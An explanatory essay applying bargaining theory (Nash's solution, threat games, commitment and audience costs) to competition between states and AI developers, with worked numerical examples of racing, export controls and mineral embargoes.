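# Bargaining under threat in AI competition: how states and firms divide the gains and the risks

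## What is being bargained over, and the basic terms of bargaining theory

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, that deals with parties who could all gain from an agreement but want different agreements. Economists developed it for cases such as an employer negotiating with a trade union. States and companies competing in artificial intelligence (AI) are in a similar position. They might each do better by coordinating on how fast to build advanced systems and with what safeguards, but they disagree over who should give way. Much of the writing on the subject is about the future development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain, or of superintelligence, which would greatly exceed those humans.

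### Who bargains, and over what

States bargain with each other, and most of the literature focuses on the United States and China. Companies also bargain with each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind compete for customers, and one that delays a release for extra testing may lose business to one that does not. Companies also bargain with governments, which can regulate, subsidise or buy from them.

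These dealings affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that OpenAI has opposed some regulations, including rules on copyrighted material, by arguing that they would hurt American prospects in the race against China. A company can thus use the rivalry between two states as leverage against its own government. Companies at least have a government that can hold them all to one rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that regulation can sometimes control a race to the bottom, in which competitors undercut one another's safety standards, but that this is hard to do beyond a sovereign state's borders.

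The most obvious stake is income. Access to chips and to the best models matters partly for its own sake and partly because it determines who earns the income later. Governments worry most about military and political power. In the extreme case, one party would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it impose terms on all rivals. It is an open question whether AI would ever give anyone such a lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that it would take a very large gap in capability, and that rival states would keep closing the gap by stealing models. Power within a country is also at stake. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the few people controlling a superintelligence, whether in a company or in the security services, would hold a decisive advantage over the rest of their society.

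The parties also bargain over speed and over exposure to accidents or loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a system. Speed is awkward to trade because a developer who saves a month gains from it but also has a month less for safety work.

### Gains that divide and risks that do not

Two parties can split money in any proportion, and chips nearly so, but they cannot divide the danger of an uncontrolled superintelligence because it would befall both. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint without peer review, build this distinction into their model of two states. One variable measures the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (the winner takes all). Another measures the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, which they treat as a public cost, meaning that it threatens both the developer and the rival. This cost can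 exceed the whole value of a safe win. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) similarly assumes that one bloc or the other eventually wins a dominant position and that a catastrophe on the way would severely harm both.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person or organization that causes it. A developer who skips a round of tests keeps the time saved but passes much of the added danger to everyone else. Not every AI risk is an externality. In the race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company that has cut corners may lose its entire payoff at the end without reducing its rival's payoff. A company has good reason to limit such a private risk even without an agreement, but when the risk is shared, it has reason to count only its own part of the harm.

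A government may also accept a danger it shares with its rival to avoid one it fears for itself. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build one, ending either in loss of control or in Chinese dominance. If it considers subjection to a rival as bad as human extinction, it will build, because 10 percent is the lower risk. The two outcomes are far from equal for humanity as a whole, which is not a party to the talks.

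### Nash's solution

The standard account of how two parties divide a gain comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). It uses the set of all results the two could reach together and the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if they reach no agreement. The surplus is what an agreement adds to the sum of the disagreement payoffs.

Choosing the disagreement point takes some judgement. Narahari (2012), in *The Two Person Bargaining Problem*, offers several candidates: what a side can guarantee itself against a rival bent on hurting it, the outcome both sides would naturally expect without a deal, or the result of threats that each has chosen. These could differ greatly for two AI developers.

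Nash did not model the haggling. He listed properties that a reasonable result should have and looked for a rule with all of them. Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, puts the properties, or axioms, in plain words:

- Efficiency: no other available deal would make both sides better off.
- Symmetry: switching the labels on the two sides does not change the result, so sides in identical positions get the same.
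- Invariance: the result does not depend on the units in which anyone measures a side's utility, that is, how much it values an outcome.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: if some options drop out that the parties would not have chosen anyway, the result stays as it was.

Narahari counts five axioms because he adds individual rationality, the requirement that no side accept less than its disagreement payoff. The extra axiom does not change the solution. Roth (1977), in *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem*, showed that individual rationality can even replace efficiency without changing the result.

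Only one rule satisfies the axioms. Write x₁ and x₂ for what the sides get and d₁ and d₂ for their disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the available deal that maximises

(x₁ − d₁) × (x₂ − d₂),

the product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point.

The proof begins by rescaling both sides' gains, whose units are arbitrary, so that the deal with the largest product is at (1, 1). No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, a lottery giving it a small chance and (1, 1) the rest would have a product above 1, which contradicts the choice of (1, 1). All the available deals therefore fit inside a square that treats the two sides alike and has one edge along the line where gains add up to 2. If the whole square were available, efficiency and symmetry would select (1, 1). The last axiom implies that (1, 1) remains the answer when the unavailable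 deals are removed from the square.

The lotteries in this proof let the parties share a prize that cannot be divided, and Nash allows that they might agree to let chance decide who gains. It is hard to imagine two governments tossing a coin for a decisive strategic advantage in AI, so the theory fits bargaining over income and chips better than bargaining over that advantage.

Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. This fits AI competition badly, because racing, embargoes and sabotage all affect a rival without its consent. Nash dropped the assumption in a second paper in 1953, in which each side commits beforehand to a threat.

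### A worked division

Nash's example is a swap without money. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and receives a pen, a toy and a knife. By the utilities in Nash's table, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The product of their gains, 60, is the highest they can reach. The two gains can't be compared with each other because each man's utility scale is arbitrary. A trade of AI chips for rules on testing would resemble this swap more than a division of cash.

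When the parties can transfer to each other something that both value at the same rate, the rule simplifies so that each gains the same amount over its disagreement payoff. In an example with invented numbers, a leader (the side ahead in AI capability) and a laggard (the side behind) can reach an agreement worth 100. Without one they race, developing AI as fast as possible and doing less safety work than either would choose if it had no rival. Racing gives the leader 40 and the laggard 10.

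The disagreement payoffs add up to 50, so the surplus is 50. Each side gets its disagreement payoff plus half the surplus, which makes 65 for the leader and 35 for the laggard. The product of their gains is 25 × 25 = 625. An even split of the 100 would give 10 × 40 = 400. In general,

a side's share = ½ × (total + own disagreement payoff − rival's disagreement payoff).

The leader's share is ½ × (100 + 40 − 10) = 65. This calculation subtracts the rival's prospects in a race, so a side can add 5 to its share either by improving its own prospects by 10 or by worsening its rival's by 10, which is why threats can increase a side's share.

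Shared risk changes the division only when it lowers one side's disagreement payoff more than the other's. If racing carries a danger that takes 8 off each side's expected payoff, and the agreement removes that danger, the disagreement payoffs fall to 32 and 2 and the surplus grows from 50 to 66. Both sides have more reason to sign, but the division is still 65 to 35. If the race instead has a 20 percent chance of leaving both with nothing, the expected payoffs are 32 and 8, and the division moves to 62 and 38. The leader's share falls because it has more to lose from the same disaster, which weakens its bargaining position more.

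The division is not necessarily fair, because the rule takes the leader's 40 as given, whether it came from better research or from stolen designs. When Nash writes of "fair bargains", he means only what two rational and equally skilled people would agree to.

The rule also describes only how the parties would divide a gain if they reached a deal. Nash assumes that rational parties will agree. Rasmusen drops that assumption in a model where each side chooses how tough to be, and being tougher brings a larger share but makes the talks more likely to collapse. In his basic example, the two sides would split the prize equally, but the talks fail half the time. Under other assumptions about how toughness affects the risk of collapse, the chance of failure falls to a third or to about 17 percent, and the split stays equal. The predicted split is therefore a poor guide to whether the parties will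 reach a deal.

### Three games between two developers

Whether the sides can reach a deal depends on what each would do without one. Game theorists model this with small standard games. In the tables below, developers A and B each either hold back or race, and A's payoff is listed first.

The prisoner's dilemma takes its name from two suspects who each do better by informing on the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these payoffs to set out the case for racing, which they go on to attack:

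| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets more by racing (4 rather than 3, or 2 rather than 0), and the same is true of B. So both race and get 2 each, although restraint by both would have given them 3 each. In bargaining terms, mutual racing is the disagreement point and mutual restraint adds a total surplus of 2. Promising restraint is not enough to secure this surplus, because each side would gain by breaking its promise. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds this structure in the popular argument that a developer would like to stop but cannot, because someone else would continue.

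In the stag hunt, or assurance game, two hunters can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a hare alone. Katzke and Futerman, who call it a trust dilemma, think it the better model of a race to superintelligence. Their payoffs are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each developer now prefers to do what it expects the other to do, whether that is holding back or racing. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and the obstacle to restraint is doubt about the other side. With these payoffs, A does better by holding back if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above one in nine. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above one half. The case for trust therefore depends heavily on the claim that racing is far worse than restraint.

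Chicken is the game of two drivers heading straight at each other, where the one who swerves loses face and a crash is the worst result for both. With invented payoffs:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

In a game of chicken, a developer who is sure that the other will race does best to hold back and accept second place. Each would prefer to be the one who races, so each has a motive to appear unable to stop. If both act on that motive, neither holds back and both get their worst outcome. AI competition would fit this model if two reckless projects were worse for everyone, including the loser, than one.

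*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, classifies capability races as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt and brinkmanship as chicken. This classification is not evidence about which game real developers are in, which depends on disputed estimates. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise their own payoff table, lowering mutual racing from 2 to 1 because of the risks and racing alone from 4 to 3 because a decisive advantage may never come. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. In the revised table, however, racing is still never worse than holding back, and it is better if the rival races. The game would become a stag hunt if the payoff for racing alone were any less than 3. A prisoner's dilemma becomes chicken only if mutual racing is worse than being left behind, which requires two racers to be much more dangerous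 than one.

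## How threats change the division of gains

A threat can raise a side's share by lowering what its rival would get without a deal. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, worked out which threats the two sides should choose when each can hurt the other.

### Nash's threat game

The game has two stages. In the first, each side independently picks a threat, meaning the action it will take if the talks fail, and commits to carrying it out. The two threats together determine the disagreement point. In the second stage, the sides bargain, and the Nash solution gives the result. Each side can foresee the second stage when it picks its threat, so it chooses the one that will bring it the best deal.

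Nash showed that this game always has an equilibrium, a pair of threats that neither side would want to change alone, and that every equilibrium leads to the same final payoffs. The second stage always ends in an efficient deal, where one side can get more only if the other gets less. The two sides therefore have directly opposed interests when they choose their threats, even though both want an agreement.

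When the sides can pay each other in something both value at the same rate, the earlier formula applies: a side gets half the total, plus half the difference between its own disagreement payoff and its rival's. No threat changes the total that the sides can reach together. Side 1 wants the difference between the disagreement payoffs, d₁ − d₂, to be as large as possible and side 2 wants it as small as possible, which makes the choice of threats a zero-sum game: whatever one side gains, the other loses. Kohlberg and Neyman (2017), in *Cooperative Strategic Games*, credit this formulation to the mathematician Lloyd Shapley. They illustrate it with a game that looks perfectly even:

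| | Side 2 plays left | Side 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 plays top | 2, 1 | −1, −2 |
| Side 1 plays bottom | −2, −1 | 1, 2 |

The best total is 3, and the sides divide it 2 to 1 because side 1 threatens to play top, which would leave it 1 ahead of side 2 whatever side 2 does. Each side can guarantee itself only 0, so without this threat one might expect them to get 1.5 each.

Suppose that carrying out a threat would reduce the maker's payoff by c and the rival's by h. The threat then shifts the difference between their no-deal payoffs by h − c in the maker's favor, which adds ½(h − c) to the maker's share. The maker gains if the threat would hurt the rival more, but gains nothing if it would hurt both equally, however severe the harm. By this rule, a developer can't improve its share by threatening a reckless race that would add the same expected loss to both sides.

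Kohlberg and Neyman extend the calculation to more than two players by comparing what every possible group could do to everyone else. In one of their examples, four players each get 1 if the first player approves a project and nothing if he refuses. If he refused, he would lose 1 and the others would lose 3 in total, and the solution gives him 1.5 and each of the others about 0.83. If he also faced a penalty of 2 for refusing, he would lose 3, as much as the others combined, and the solution would give everyone 1.

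By the same method, a regulator whose approval a very large number of people need has a position worth 25 percent of everything they produce. If two regulators must both approve, their positions are worth 42 percent together, but if approval from either is enough, the figure drops to 8.5 percent. Kohlberg and Neyman have bribery in mind, but a country that is the only source of a necessary material is in much the same position as the single regulator. It would lose most of its power if a second source appeared, and it also has less power if refusal is costly. When refusing costs the regulator a fraction c of the lost output, the value of its position is multiplied by (1 − c)², so a cost of one half leaves a quarter of the value.

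### Chips against minerals

The leader and the laggard of the earlier example can reach an agreement worth 100. If they race instead, the leader gets 40 and the laggard gets 10. Suppose the laggard can cut off minerals that the leader's industry needs, which would cost the laggard 5 in lost sales and the leader 25. The leader can cut off chips, which would cost the leader 10 and the laggard 20. These figures are invented, but the United States and China have used controls of both kinds.

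If only the laggard makes its threat, the disagreement point moves from (40, 10) to (15, 5). The surplus is 80, each side gets half of it on top of its disagreement payoff, and the division is 55 to 45. If both make their threats, the leader's disagreement payoff is 40 − 25 − 10 = 5 and the laggard's is 10 − 5 − 20 = −15. The surplus is then 110, and the division is 60 to 40. The full table, with the leader's figure first in each pair, is:

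| | Laggard makes no threat | Laggard threatens to cut off minerals |
|---|---|---|
| Leader makes no threat | Without a deal: 40, 10. Division: 65, 35 | Without a deal: 15, 5. Division: 55, 45 |
| Leader threatens to cut off chips | Without a deal: 30, −10. Division: 70, 30 | Without a deal: 5, −15. Division: 60, 40 |

Threatening gets the leader 5 more and the laggard 10 more, whatever the other does, so both threaten. The laggard gains on balance because its threat does 20 more harm to the leader than to the laggard, whereas the leader's threat does only 10 more harm to the laggard than to the leader.

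In Nash's theory the two sides always reach a deal, so neither carries out its threat and they still share 100. The leader gets 5 less than it would if neither side made threats, and the laggard gets 5 more. But the threats make the outcome much worse if talks fail. Without threats, the two sides would then have 50 between them, a loss of 50 compared with a deal. With both threats, they would have −10, a loss of 110.

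Even a moderate risk that talks fail can make an exchange of threats bad for both sides. Suppose the talks have a 25 percent chance of failing whether or not anyone makes a threat. The leader can then expect 58.75 if neither side threatens and 46.25 if both do, while the laggard can expect 28.75 and 26.25. Each would still do better by threatening, whatever the other did, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma. This is true whenever the chance of failure is between one in six and one in three. Below one in six, the laggard gains from the exchange of threats, and above one in three, the leader would do better to drop its own threat. These numbers are plausible, since the chance of failure in Rasmusen's examples of tough bargaining ran from about 17 percent to 50 percent. Threats might also change the chance of failure, either by angering the other side or by making both sides more careful.

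Threats can also waste resources when the talks succeed. If the leader could build a stockpile that reduced its loss in a mineral embargo from 25 to 5, the threat of an embargo would gain the laggard nothing, and the leader's share would rise from 60 to 70. The leader would therefore benefit from spending anything less than 10 on the stockpile, even though the stockpile adds nothing to the 100 that the two sides divide.

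### Threats that do not bind and talks that fail

Nash assumes that both sides are bound by their threats. But once talks have failed, the laggard has no reason to stop selling minerals, because it would lose 5 and gain nothing. If the leader expects the laggard to see this, the threat has no effect. When neither side can bind itself, the division returns to 65-35. When only the leader can, it is 70-30, and when only the laggard can, it is 55-45. The leader's share therefore varies by 15 points depending on who can make a commitment. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling considers the main difficulty of deterrence to be making a threat persuasive. The leader could also commit first to ignoring all threats, so that the laggard would gain nothing by making one.

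Rational parties may also fail to agree. In *Hard Bargains and Lost Opportunities*, Binmore, Prouix and colleagues (1995) study a game in which one player claims a share of a cake while the other simultaneously either claims a share or opts out for a fixed payment. If the claims add up to less than the cake, each player gets their claim plus half of what is left. If they add up to more, both get nothing. Each player wants to claim as much as the other leaves but has to guess how much that is, and two reasonable guesses can lead to claims that exceed the cake.

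### Threats carried out during the talks

Governments often restrict exports first and then negotiate while the restrictions are in force. *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Contracts* (Abreu and Pearce, 2007) models this kind of bargaining. One of its examples is two countries negotiating a treaty on trade or pollution while their policies affect each other. In every period, each side makes a demand and takes an action that affects both, until one accepts the other's offer. They then sign an enforceable contract that governs their relationship from then on.

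If both sides are known to be rational, almost any efficient division can result, because each side's behaviour depends on what it expects later and many sets of expectations are self-consistent. Abreu and Pearce narrow the range of outcomes by adding a small chance that each side is stubborn. In the simplest version, a stubborn side makes a fixed demand, never accepts less, and repeats the same action until it gets what it demands. This gives a rational side a reason to pretend to be stubborn. If both pretend, they enter a war of attrition, in which each loses by waiting but hopes the other will give in.

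The chips and minerals can serve as an example if the figures are yearly payoffs. Both embargoes are in force, so the leader is getting 5 a year and the laggard −15. The leader demands 60 and offers the laggard 40. The laggard demands 50 and offers the leader 50. Compared with accepting the other's offer, waiting loses the laggard 40 − (−15) = 55 a year and the leader 50 − 5 = 45. Each is holding out for an additional 10 a year. Neither would wait unless it thought the other might soon give in, and in equilibrium each side gives in at the rate that leaves the other indifferent between waiting and giving in. This rate is the rival's yearly loss from waiting, divided by the yearly gain the rival is holding out for and multiplied by the interest rate. The leader's rate is therefore 5.5 times the interest rate, and the laggard's is 4.5 times.

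The side that gives in at the higher rate, here the leader, has the advantage. A leader who was only pretending to be stubborn would probably have given in early, so each month it holds out is strong evidence that it really is stubborn, and its reputation for stubbornness grows faster than the laggard's. In equilibrium both reputations must reach certainty at the same moment. The laggard's can catch up only if a laggard who is pretending usually gives in at the very start, so that one who doesn't will at once look much more stubborn. By Abreu and Pearce's formula, the laggard gives in immediately about 71 percent of the time if each side starts with a one in a thousand chance of being stubborn, and about 92 percent of the time if that chance is one in a million. The laggard asked for too much, since Nash's theory gives it 40, which the leader was offering all along.

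Abreu and Pearce also conclude from the formula that, while waiting, a side should choose an action that hurts the other without hurting itself too much. If the laggard kept selling minerals during the talks, the leader would lose only 20 a year instead of 45 by waiting, and the laggard's position would be even weaker.

Their main result is that, as the chance of stubbornness approaches zero, both sides' payoffs approach those in Nash's threat theory. A side can secure nearly that payoff by demanding its Nash share, carrying out its Nash threat and never changing either. This works even against a rival whose demands and actions vary over time. Abreu and Pearce reach the same solution by another route in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (2015), following up a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue. They add that enforcing threats is much less of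 a problem in a long-running game than in Nash's original one, where a side has to carry out its threat after bargaining is over. In the long-running game, the embargo is already hurting the rival and may still bring a concession.

The result depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the parties can sign enforceable contracts. Without them, as Abreu and Pearce acknowledge, a great many divisions are again possible, even with stubborn types. Two companies under the same government may be able to rely on a court to enforce a contract, but two rival governments cannot. The second is that a stubborn side openly declares which stubborn type it is. Wolitzky (2011) dropped this assumption and allowed for types that nobody can tell apart at first. He showed that, with the same total probability of stubbornness, almost any efficient division can then result, as long as neither side gets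 less than it could secure alone. The 60 to 40 division therefore has better support than Nash's two-stage game alone gives it, but it is still not a firm prediction for a treaty between states.

### What counts as a disagreement payoff

An outside option is what a side would get if it left the talks for good and did something else. Economists often use outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula, a practice that Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) call naive in *An outside option experiment*. In their analysis, an outside option affects the deal only if the bargainer would otherwise leave.

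Suppose that two equally patient sides take turns making offers over how to divide the 100 and get nothing while they argue. They will split it about evenly. If the leader can also leave and race for a payoff of 40, the split stays even, because a threat to give up 50 for 40 is not credible. Nash's formula, with 40 and 10 as the disagreement payoffs, would instead give the leader 65. If leaving were worth 60 to the leader, the laggard would have to offer 60 to keep it from leaving, but no more, whereas Nash's formula would give the leader 75. When leaving is worth 40, the laggard's mineral threat has no effect on the split if it only lowers that payoff to 15, because the leader would not have left even for 40.

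When Binmore and colleagues tested the two predictions on people in a laboratory, theirs did well in comparison with the conventional one.

*The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) shows how to reconcile the two views. It compares two models in which the sides take turns making offers. In the first, they want to settle because they are impatient, and in the second because the talks might break down. Both models lead to Nash's solution if the disagreement point is the right one, which is what the sides get while the talks continue in the first model and what they would get after a breakdown in the second.

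The effect of racing and embargoes on the division of gains depends on whether they take place during the talks. Developers don't normally stop building while governments talk, and export controls can stay in force throughout. Losses incurred during the talks belong in the disagreement point, and Nash's threat theory applies to them. A threat to walk out for good, by contrast, should change the division only if the side making it would prefer leaving to accepting the current offer, or if the talks might collapse anyway.

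Outside options also undermine the pretence of stubbornness on which Abreu and Pearce's result depends. If the rival would rather leave than give in, pretending to be stubborn only drives it away. In experiments by Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), outside options reduced the pretence and sped up agreement, but only when participants shared a view of what counted as an obstinate demand. Participants also walked out too often, so outcomes were no more efficient than without outside options. Heggedal and colleagues attribute this to a concern for fairness. If governments behave similarly, resentment may lead a side with a good alternative to walk out even when the theory predicts that it will settle.

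The same disagreement arises when there are more than two parties. A group of states might threaten to make a separate deal among themselves. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive from a set of axioms that the full agreement must give such a group at least what it could get alone, but that this amount is only a minimum, not a baseline to which a share of the surplus is added. In Kohlberg and Neyman's method, by contrast, every group's power to harm the others affects the division, even if the group would never have reason to use it.

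### Deterrence, compellence and extortion

Nash's formula works the same way whether a threat is meant to deter or to compel. Deterrence aims to prevent an action, as when a state threatens to retaliate if anyone sabotages its data centres. Compellence aims to make someone change what they are already doing, as when a state threatens an embargo unless a rival halts a training run. Political scientists generally find compellence harder, because the target has to back down in public and may fear that giving in will only bring further demands.

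The best-studied compellent threats are nuclear. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) define nuclear compellence as demanding a change in the status quo while openly or tacitly threatening to use a nuclear weapon. They find only ten cases since 1945, far fewer than influential earlier research suggests. The count depends on how the status quo is defined, which will often be disputed in AI. Demanding that a rival stop scaling up its models is compellence if steady scaling is the status quo, but deterrence if each new model counts as a new action.

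Promises, like threats, can deter or compel. *Credible Commitments*, a university lecture, gives the example of persuading North Korea to abandon its nuclear programme by threatening to cut off aid or strike its power plants, or by promising to invest. A threat hurts its maker only if it fails, whereas a promise has to be kept if it succeeds. The laggard would give up nothing if its threat to cut off minerals succeeded, but if it won the same concession with a promise, it would have to deliver what it had promised. Threats therefore appeal to a side that is confident they will succeed.

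Extortion is a threat of harm made to obtain something to which one has no claim. One sign of it is that the threatened act would be pointless except as a way to extract a concession. Both embargoes in the example fit, because each would hurt the side that imposed it and bring it no direct benefit. Racing does not fit, since the leader gains 40 from it and might well do it anyway. The test is imperfect, because a seller who holds out for a better price also threatens to lose a sale, yet this is not extortion, since the buyer had no right to the goods at the old price. A leader might also believe that withholding chips makes it safer, in which case the embargo would not be pointless.

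Whether a threat is justified can also depend on whether it is meant to prevent a wrong. Finkelstein (1999), in *Threats and Preemptive Practices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to threaten a harm that would be wrong to inflict, if the aim is to discourage a wrongful act. Her example is a military commander who threatens an enemy with disproportionate retaliation. A state that threatens an embargo could appeal to this argument if it wants to stop a rival's training run that really would endanger others without their consent, but not if it wants a larger share of the income. In practice, a government can make both demands at once and describe them both as a matter of safety.

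### Whether anyone should keep a bargain made under threat

Nash's theory does not show that the laggard deserves the 5 points it gains from the exchange of threats. Kohlberg and Neyman use the same calculation to measure how strongly officials are tempted to demand bribes. They hope it will help lawmakers reduce the temptation, and they don't mean that the official is entitled to the money.

There is a good case that a bargain made under threat creates no obligation. The weaker party agreed only to avoid a harm that the other had no right to inflict, and if people reliably keep promises made under threat, threats become more profitable. But if this argument were applied strictly, few agreements between rival powers would be binding, because almost every disagreement point partly reflects what each side could do to the other. A laggard could say it signed any AI treaty out of fear of the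 leader, and the leader could say it signed out of fear of losing access to minerals.

A treaty on testing or the speed of development also protects people who made no threats and had no part in the talks, which is a reason to keep its safety rules even if the accompanying payments were extorted. The reasons for honoring the rules and the payments can differ, and a government that resents the payments could try to renegotiate them while keeping the rules.

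Schwarz and Sonin's *A Theory of Brinkmanship Conflicts and Commitments* examines whether parties will keep a bargain when an aggressor demands concessions by threatening war and neither side can bind itself to anything. If the victim pays everything at once, the aggressor can take the money and make the same threat again. A continuous stream of payments works better, because the aggressor would lose the remaining payments by attacking. The paper shows that such payments can support a lasting peace between parties who are indifferent to risk, even if the payments shift the balance of power. If the parties dislike risk, there may be no payment stream that keeps the peace. This gives the leader in the example a reason to pay the laggard year by year, as the minerals arrive.

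## What makes a threat or a promise believable

The laggard would rather not carry out its threatened mineral embargo, so the leader has no reason to believe the threat. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that a bargainer in this position can gain by irreversibly giving up its freedom to choose, as long as the other side can see that it has done so.

Schelling's example is a house worth $20,000 to the buyer. If the buyer just says he won't pay more than $16,000, the seller can wait for him to give way. But suppose he first makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more in total than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. However, the seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer from the bet. A commitment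 is only firm if the people who could undo it are hard to reach or persuade.

The laggard could similarly pass a law that stops mineral exports on a fixed date unless there is an agreement. The law would work best if the legislature could not meet in time to repeal it.

Some threats are believable without any arrangement to back them up. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observes that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, whereas he had heard French people doubt that those troops would defend France. A threat to race is often more like the threat to defend California, because the side making it partly wants to race anyway.

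### Threatening to race

"We will race if you do" combines a threat with an implied promise to hold back if the other side does. The payoffs in the three games described earlier show when developer A would have reason to carry out each part:

| | Threat: A races if B races | Promise: A holds back if B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Credible (2 rather than 0) | Not credible (3 rather than 4) |
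| Stag hunt | Credible (1 rather than 0) | Credible (10 rather than 2) |
| Chicken | Not credible (0 rather than 1) | Not credible (3 rather than 4) |

In the first two games the threat is credible without any special arrangement, because A would rather race than be the only one holding back, but the promise is credible only in the stag hunt.

It is also hard to pay the leader to give up its threat to race. The leader gets 40 from racing and will not stop for less, and it may still be tempted to race after taking the payment. The laggard, by contrast, would give up nothing by dropping its plan for an embargo, since the embargo would only hurt the laggard.

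The same self-interest makes the threat a poor deterrent. If B thinks A will race whatever happens, B gains nothing by holding back. To influence B, A has to convince B that it will hold back if B does. In a prisoner's dilemma, A therefore needs help making its promise believable, not its threat.

### Delegation, reputation and sunk costs

A bargainer can give up a choice by handing it to someone else. A negotiator with fixed instructions cannot make concessions, however attractive they are. Schelling gives the example of an American administration that negotiates under a law passed by Congress, when everyone knows that Congress will not meet again in time to change it. An agent may also have its own motives. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more convincingly than a driver can, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

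The agent can be a machine. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes the Soviet Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible when automated systems back them, because people then have less control.

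A government could strengthen its threat to race by giving an agency the money and a standing order to match any large training run by its rival. But a false intelligence report could then start a race that nobody wanted. People who can overrule an automated system do not always do so. In 2003, as Hammond and colleagues recount, an American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it. Delegation would be more useful for restraint, for example through a law that forbids training runs above a certain size as long as the rival keeps to the same limit.

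Reputation makes a threat credible when giving in once would weaken a side's position elsewhere. A union that deals with many employers can say that if it concedes to one, the rest will ask for the same. An employer that deals with only one union can't make this argument. The argument works only if others know both what the side demanded and what it finally accepted. A government negotiating over chips with many countries could use it. But reputation matters only if there will be later negotiations, so a government that believes the AI race will give the winner a decisive strategic advantage has little reason to protect its reputation.

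Sunk costs can also make a threat credible. Suppose that racing would bring a developer 40 in income but require 30 to build data centres and 15 to run them. Before it builds them, racing would lose it 5, so its threat to race is empty. Once it has built them, it can't recover the 30, and racing would leave it 25 better off than stopping. The spending may also be evidence of intent, since few developers would spend 30 on a bluff. This evidence is ambiguous in AI because data centres also serve ordinary customers. Building data centres to improve a bargaining position also makes an agreement more expensive. In this example, the developer would have agreed to hold back without payment before building them, but would want at least 25 afterwards.

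### Public statements

Heads of government can make a threat harder to abandon by announcing it publicly. *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon, 1994) uses the term "audience costs" for what they would then lose at home by backing down. If the laggard's president has publicly promised an embargo and would lose support worth 8 by not imposing it, imposing it at a cost of 5 becomes the better choice.

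In Fearon's model, a crisis is a war of attrition in which each side decides at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. Audience costs grow as the public confrontation continues, so a government that is bluffing has reason to drop out early. One that stays in shows its opponent that it may prefer fighting to conceding.

Experiments support only part of this account. *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) discusses a 2007 study in which Tomz tested whether leaders can raise their audience costs by displaying force before a conflict. He found no evidence that they can, though he did find higher audience costs for leaders who backed down after fighting had begun. The first finding is a problem for the theory, because a president who can't adjust the penalty for backing down can't use it to show different degrees of determination.

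Audience costs may also make disputes more common. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) finds that higher audience costs lead a country to stand firm and its opponents to back down. Because the country expects this, it starts more disputes.

A president's promise that the country will win the AI race adds little to the credibility of racing, which was already high, but it makes restraint politically harder. If the president would now lose support worth 10 by accepting a limit, the least the leading country will accept rises from 40 to 50. Negotiators who want to avoid this can agree to keep their talks secret, which Schelling mentions as a remedy when both sides fear that public commitments will end in stalemate.

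### Brinkmanship

A threat to cause a disaster that would also destroy the side making it is hard to believe. Others will more readily believe that a government would do something that might get out of control. In brinkmanship, one side raises the risk of disaster and leaves the outcome partly to chance, hoping the other will give in first.

A threat can have some credibility even when carrying it out would be irrational, because governments do not fully control events or themselves. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy announced that the United States would respond to any nuclear missile launched from Cuba with full retaliation against the Soviet Union. Schelling thought that such a response would probably have been irrational, but he did not find the threat entirely incredible. He added that a single missile could have set off an all-out war even if Kennedy had promised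 moderation.

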